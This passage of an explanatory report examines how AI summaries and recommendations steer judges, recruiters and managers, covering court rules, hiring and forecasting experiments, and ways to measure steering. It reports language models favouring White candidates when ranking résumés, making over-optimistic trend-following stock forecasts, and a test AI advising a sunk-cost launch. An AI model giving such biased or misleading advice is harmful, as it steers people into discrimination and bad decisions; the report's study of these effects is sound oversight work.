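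Citations let a judge check what an AI summary includes but not what it leaves out. Rodriguez gives the example of uploading all the evidence in an age discrimination case and asking AI to identify statements that appear discriminatory. If the file contains ten and the tool finds eight, he can confirm that all eight are real and still miss the two that might have decided the case. A court could measure this risk by planting a few relevant statements in closed files and counting how many the tool finds.

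A first draft does more than a summary because it sets the order of the issues, the standard for deciding each one and the result. Accepting the result is then easier than changing it, since a change means rewriting the reasons. Writing can also be part of deciding. A judge may begin with a firm view and discover, while trying to justify it, that the evidence doesn't support it. A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any result, so judges who have it draft their reasons may never discover such a problem, even if they decided first.

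### What court rules control

Courts have responded with different rules. After the New Jersey errors, Judge Julien Neals banned generative AI from legal research and drafting in his chambers. The Los Angeles court is testing an AI tool for a year, only on certain civil motions. Pakistan's Supreme Court lets judges use JudgeGPT but requires them to verify its references and keep human oversight.

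Other courts accept AI for some tasks but not others. The High Court of Kerala's 2025 policy for the Indian state's district courts forbids judges from using AI to reach findings or judgments. It allows approved tools for other work and requires courts to record each use. Guidance for judges in England and Wales advises against using AI for legal research and analysis but lists summarising text as a potentially useful task, if done with care. Under that guidance, judges generally do not have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. In the European Union, systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law are high-risk under the AI Act, so the oversight duty in Article 14 will apply to them.

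Advising against using AI for legal research makes sense as a defence against invented cases. But using it to summarise is not clearly safer if the concern is that AI will steer decisions, because an opposing lawyer can find an invented case more easily than an argument missing from a summary. Kerala's distinction between assistance and findings is also hard to maintain in practice. In the eviction example, the judge made every finding personally, but the summary had left out the issue that mattered most to the outcome.

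Kerala's record of use is more helpful here, since it lets a court find the cases that a faulty tool may have affected. A court could also send the AI summary to both parties before the hearing, and the tenant's lawyer would see that the rent payment was missing. This takes little work, and the parties have a strong reason to look for omissions. It doesn't help a debtor who never responds, whose case still depends on someone with four minutes to read the file.

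## Hiring, forecasting and strategy in companies

Companies rarely have anyone like an opposing lawyer in court, who may catch what a judge has missed, because rejected applicants seldom learn the real reason and nobody can appeal against a strategy. Most of the evidence on AI advice to managers therefore comes from experiments with invented or reconstructed decisions.

### Copying a biased recommendation

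In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people screening job applications correct an AI's racial bias or copy it. Their analysis covers 528 people recruited online and 1,526 rounds of screening for 16 jobs, from construction manager and nurse practitioner to housekeeper and usher. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. All were men, and their names and memberships of student and community groups signalled their race. Other people had rated the four qualified candidates' work histories as about equally good.

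The researchers simulated the AI's advice. In the severe version, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. In the moderate version, about three quarters of its recommendations went to one group. The researchers took that rate from three real language models, which had favoured White candidates when ranking résumés. They also tested bias in the opposite direction. Each participant had one round with severe bias, one with moderate bias, one with balanced advice and one without AI.

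Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose two White candidates.

| AI's advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
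| No AI | 49% | 41% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 9% | 14% |

The paper's headline figure, that people favoured the AI's preferred group up to 90% of the time, applies to severe bias in high-status jobs. Participants chose three of the four qualified candidates, so a rate of 90% gives each White candidate a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others a 55% chance. It doesn't mean that 90% of interviewees were White. Under moderate bias, each White candidate had about an 88% chance and each of the others about 63%. Employers should probably worry more about the moderate result, because real models produced that level of bias.

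The four candidates were equally good, so participants lost very little by following the AI. They could use its recommendation to break a tie and could defend each choice individually. The discrimination is visible only across many choices, which a recruiter working through one shortlist at a time may never compare. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would choose a clearly worse candidate because a biased AI recommended them. But employers often have several good applicants for a job, and a reviewer meant to prevent discrimination would need to notice it in these cases.

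People were also poor judges of the AI's influence on them. Some participants said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to their decisions. Yet severe bias in the recommendations moved these participants' choices by an average of 49 points when it contradicted common stereotypes about race and job status, though by only 4 points when it matched them. The analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason not to accept a manager's assurance that the AI made no difference.

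### A bias test before the task

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Wilson and colleagues report that taking it first could increase by 13% the selection of candidates who don't fit the stereotype for a job.

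The evidence for this is thin. The order of the tasks significantly changed how strongly job status affected people's choices, but no direct comparison between people who took the test first and people who took it later was statistically significant. The 13% figure comes from Black candidates for high-status jobs. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the change came mainly from participants choosing them less often for low-status jobs, which doesn't help those applicants. Because the significant effect concerned job status in general, it doesn't establish that the test made people copy the AI less.

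Participants came from a general online panel and most often reported "a small amount" of hiring experience. None of them would have to work with the people they chose or explain the choice to an employer. Hiring experience made no clear difference to the results, but that may not hold for people who hire for a living.

### Better AI and less effort

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform, at their usual rates, to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew the right answer for every candidate.

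Each recruiter worked either without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. All the recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The main results come from the other 32 applications.

Dell'Acqua expected the better AI to make recruiters less careful, for a reason that involves no misjudgment on their part. In his model, a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and studying the application costs C but always reveals the right answer. The recruiter sees the AI's signal and estimates the chance that the candidate is good. Studying the application is worthwhile only if that estimate is uncertain enough:

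C < P(good | signal) < 1 − C.

Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter and the effort of studying an application, C, is 0.2. Studying always leads to the correct decision, so it gives the recruiter 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the AI's advice is 75% likely to be right, accepting it gives an expected 0.75, so the recruiter studies the application. If the advice is 85% likely to be right, accepting it gives 0.85, and the recruiter stops studying. The better AI leaves the recruiter slightly better off but lowers the company's accuracy from 100% to 85%, because the company wants accuracy and the recruiter also has to consider effort.

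The results on effort fit this argument. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI and followed its recommendations more often. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Recruiters with the 75% AI did significantly better on a ten-point measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but the difference in how often they chose correctly was too small to rule out chance.

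The economist Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out a more serious problem, which is that the better AI would have beaten every group of recruiters with imperfect help or none. He worked out these accuracy rates from Dell'Acqua's results:

| AI | AI alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better | 85% | 74.4% |

By this reading, recruiters with the better AI lost more than ten correct answers in every 100 by not following its advice. They put in less effort than the other group but still overrode the AI too often. Dell'Acqua also estimates that recruiters became less accurate by following the better AI more often, even though a recruiter who followed it every time would have been right in 85% of cases. His estimate assumes that the AI's quality affected accuracy only through how often people followed it, but his own theory is that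 it also affected how hard they worked.

The model leads to a different conclusion because, in the model, effort always reveals the truth, whereas recruiters working alone in the experiment were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Experienced recruiters did better than inexperienced ones with the weaker AI but worse with the better or perfect one, apparently because they were more willing to trust their own judgment, which helped only when it could add something to the AI's recommendation.

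Collins concludes that companies should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. That seems right when only a maths score counts, but it is less clear for ordinary hiring, where a recruiter may learn something in a phone call that the AI didn't have. In either case, the experiment doesn't justify buying a worse AI. Its results are a reason to find out what recruiters can add before paying them to look for it.

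(Popular accounts sometimes get the results wrong. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* reports that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with no AI, but Dell'Acqua found that on average both imperfect AIs improved accuracy.)

### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives saw a chart of recent share prices for the chip-maker Nvidia and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. Half then consulted ChatGPT, and the other half discussed the share with their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Peer discussion made forecasts more cautious and more accurate.

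The shift towards optimism has much better support than the loss of accuracy. Nearly 300 executives each provided a separate observation of how their forecast changed, but accuracy also depends on what happened to the price of a single share. Suppose the price starts at $130, and the peer group forecasts $132 on average and the ChatGPT group $140. The peer group would be closer if the price ended at $125, and the ChatGPT group would be closer if it ended at $145, even though everyone's reasoning was the same in both cases. Recruiting another 3,000 executives to forecast the same price would not solve this problem.

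Nvidia was also an unusual choice. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the researchers picked it because its price had risen so much. A share like that severely tests any adviser that tends to assume trends will continue.

Language models do seem to have that tendency. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave models past returns and price charts and asked for short-term forecasts. The models forecast that trends would continue, although returns on individual shares tend to reverse. Their forecasts were too optimistic overall, and their ranges were too narrow. Changing the prompt reduced the bias only modestly, according to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026). These findings make it more plausible that ChatGPT would mislead executives about other rising shares. But they concern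 only the models' forecasts, so they can't show how much of a forecast a manager would adopt.

The experiment compared ChatGPT with peers, so its results don't show how ChatGPT compares with a second look at the chart. The advice to discuss a forecast with colleagues may still be sound, but a company can check it on its own business. It can ask managers to forecast next month's sales of 50 products, record each first forecast, the AI's advice and the final forecast, and soon see which came closest. It should repeat this over several months, because a general downturn would make every optimistic forecast look bad.

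### Writing a strategy

Strategies are harder to judge than forecasts, which eventually turn out right or wrong. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked 976 managers recruited online to plan a profitable start-up that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years. The managers watched a short video on how to build a strategy from explicit causes and effects, then each wrote a plan alone and estimated its chance of success. To revise their plans, some continued alone, some used GPT-4o as an ordinary chatbot, and some used a "guided" version of it that passed requests to specialised assistants set up to reason about causes in the same way as the video.

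Two human experts rated every plan from 1 to 5 without knowing how its author had worked. The table shows how much each kind of AI changed the results compared with revising alone.

| | All managers | Managers with PhDs | Ten or more years in management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of managers | 976 | 113 | 184 |
| Own estimate of success, chatbot | +1.7 points | +4.7 points | +0.8 points |
| Own estimate of success, guided AI | +3.3 points | +8.4 points | +4.0 points |
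| Expert rating, chatbot | +0.26 | +0.55 | +0.20 |
| Expert rating, guided AI | −0.03 | +0.16 | +0.42 |

Across the whole group, the ordinary chatbot led to slightly better plans. The guided AI raised managers' hopes without raising the experts' ratings. (An earlier abstract of the paper reported no gain in quality from either kind of AI, so readers may meet both versions.)

Camuffo and colleagues conclude that the guided AI's effect depended on who used it. Managers with PhDs became much more optimistic without writing significantly better plans, while experienced managers wrote better ones. The earlier abstract calls the guided AI "like-minded", and the researchers suggest that PhDs may have taken its familiar causal language as confirmation of their own ideas. Another possible explanation comes from the chat records. PhDs using the guided AI more often handed over the whole task, and 64%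 of them asked only one question, compared with 34% of PhDs using the chatbot. Experienced managers more often asked the guided AI to evaluate or refine what they had.

The contrast between education and experience is unproven. The two groups' gains in quality from the guided AI differ by 0.26 points, but with so few managers in each group, this gap could easily be due to chance, as could the difference in optimism. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of like-mindedness, because the guided AI differed from the chatbot in structure as well as style of reasoning.

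According to the published abstract, experienced managers improved "without confidence inflation", but with the guided AI their confidence in their plans rose by 0.39 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.23 across all managers. Their plans also improved, so the extra confidence may have been justified. Managers with PhDs are more worrying for a company, because a board may take a manager's great confidence when presenting a plan as a sign that the plan is good.

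### Advice to continue a failing project

A trial at the University of Stavanger in Norway tests whether good AI advice makes managers more willing to follow bad advice later. Rønning (2026) describes the design in *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*. Participants with at least a year's leadership experience work through three cases. In the first two, one group gets helpful AI advice and the other gets none. For example, the AI advises valuing a warehouse at $4.44 million, based on comparable sales, instead of starting from the seller's figure of $5.2 million.

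In the third case, both groups decide whether to continue a project that has already cost $90 million. A competitor has a better and cheaper product, and a full launch is forecast to lose money. After giving a first answer, everyone sees AI advice to spend another $10 million and launch, to "protect the invested capital". The advice rests on the sunk-cost fallacy, which treats money that can't be recovered as a reason to spend more. If leaders who received good advice earlier shift further towards launching than the other group, the good advice has probably made them less careful.

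The trial's registry entry of 6 November 2026 lists it as completed but gives no results. The trial reached only 102 eligible leaders, about half its target. With 53 in one group and 49 in the other, it could reliably detect a large effect, such as a rise from 30% to 57% in the share who end up choosing the launch, but could easily miss a rise from 30% to 40%. A finding of no significant difference would therefore be weak evidence on whether good advice makes people careless.

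### Why managers' decisions are hard to audit

An auditor can check a benefits clerk's decision within days by comparing the file with the rules. But a company may need a year to learn whether a new employee is any good and five years to learn whether a strategy worked, and by then it may have replaced both the manager and the AI.

Experts may also disagree about which decision was right. Camuffo and colleagues had both human experts and two language models rate the plans. The two models gave the same quality score barely more often than chance would produce, and agreement between the models and the experts was little better. But the average ratings from the models and the experts correlated at 0.74, so they ranked the plans in a fairly similar order. A company judging strategies may therefore do better to ask several people which of two plans is stronger than to ask one person to score a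 plan out of five.

The hardest problem is that a company never sees how the options it rejected would have turned out. Suppose it hires the 20 applicants its system ranks highest out of 100, and 16 of them do well. If 16 of any 20 applicants would have done well, neither the system nor the manager improved the result, but the company can't tell because it has no record of how the other 80 would have performed. Courts likewise can't see how the defendants they detain would have behaved on release.

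Managers also influence the outcomes that the company later uses to judge them. A manager who believes in a new employee may give that person better projects and more help, and the employee may succeed as a result. If the manager's belief came from the AI's recommendation, the AI will appear to have predicted a success that it helped cause.

### Randomising the advice

A company doesn't need to know which decisions were right to measure how strongly advice steers its managers. Like a court testing whether drafts steer judges, it can randomise which option the advice favours:

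steering = share who choose A when the system recommends A − share who choose A when it recommends B.

To measure how much its system's recommendations steer managers, a company could take closed files from 200 past vacancies and have a panel pick two finalists of similar quality for each. It would then attach the system's recommendation to one finalist at random and ask managers who don't know the cases to choose between the two. If they choose finalist A in 65 of the 100 cases where the system recommends A, and in 35 of the 100 where it recommends B, the steering effect is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13. By this estimate, the recommendation determines the outcome in at least 30 cases out of 100, even though managers formally make every choice.

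Advice probably influences choices most when candidates are nearly equal, so the sample should also include pairs in which one finalist is clearly better and the system recommends the other. The company can test for the copying that Wilson and colleagues found by making the simulated advice favour one group in half of the sets and swapping the names on otherwise identical résumés. It should do this only with closed files, because a deliberately biased recommendation could keep a real applicant from getting a job.

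With live vacancies, the company can instead randomise whether managers see the genuine recommendation, as researchers did with judges, and compare how often they pick the system's first choice with and without seeing it. The test should run under normal conditions, including deadlines and any penalty for overriding the AI, since those may be partly why people comply.

Few companies make 200 strategic decisions, but one company can give the same decision to many managers. Rønning's project case is a useful model because it fixes the options, the wording of the advice and the preferred answer in advance. A company could give such a case to 60 managers, half with a memo that recommends continuing and half with one that recommends stopping. With groups this small, chance could produce a gap of up to about 25 percentage points between them, so the company should use several cases before drawing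 conclusions. It could also let managers question an AI that defends each recommendation, since persuasive replies affected the consultants who tried to check a model's analysis.

Camuffo and colleagues advise companies to rely less on managers' self-reports and more on their behavior, such as how often they revise a decision, how they divide their time and what information they look up. Dell'Acqua measured recruiters' effort this way, by recording their time and clicks. But spending more time on a file doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision.

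To find out whether the steering also does harm, the company has to observe some of the options it would normally reject. It could interview 40 randomly chosen applicants from just below the system's cut-off and 40 from just above it, without telling the interviewers which group each applicant is in. If 12 of those above the cut-off and ten of those below it pass, there is little sign that the cut-off is separating good applicants from bad ones. The test would require 40 extra interviews and give a result within weeks.

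Job performance takes much longer to measure. If 80% of new employees normally do well, showing reliably that the system raises this to 85% would take about 900 hires made with its advice and 900 made without it, followed by a year's wait.
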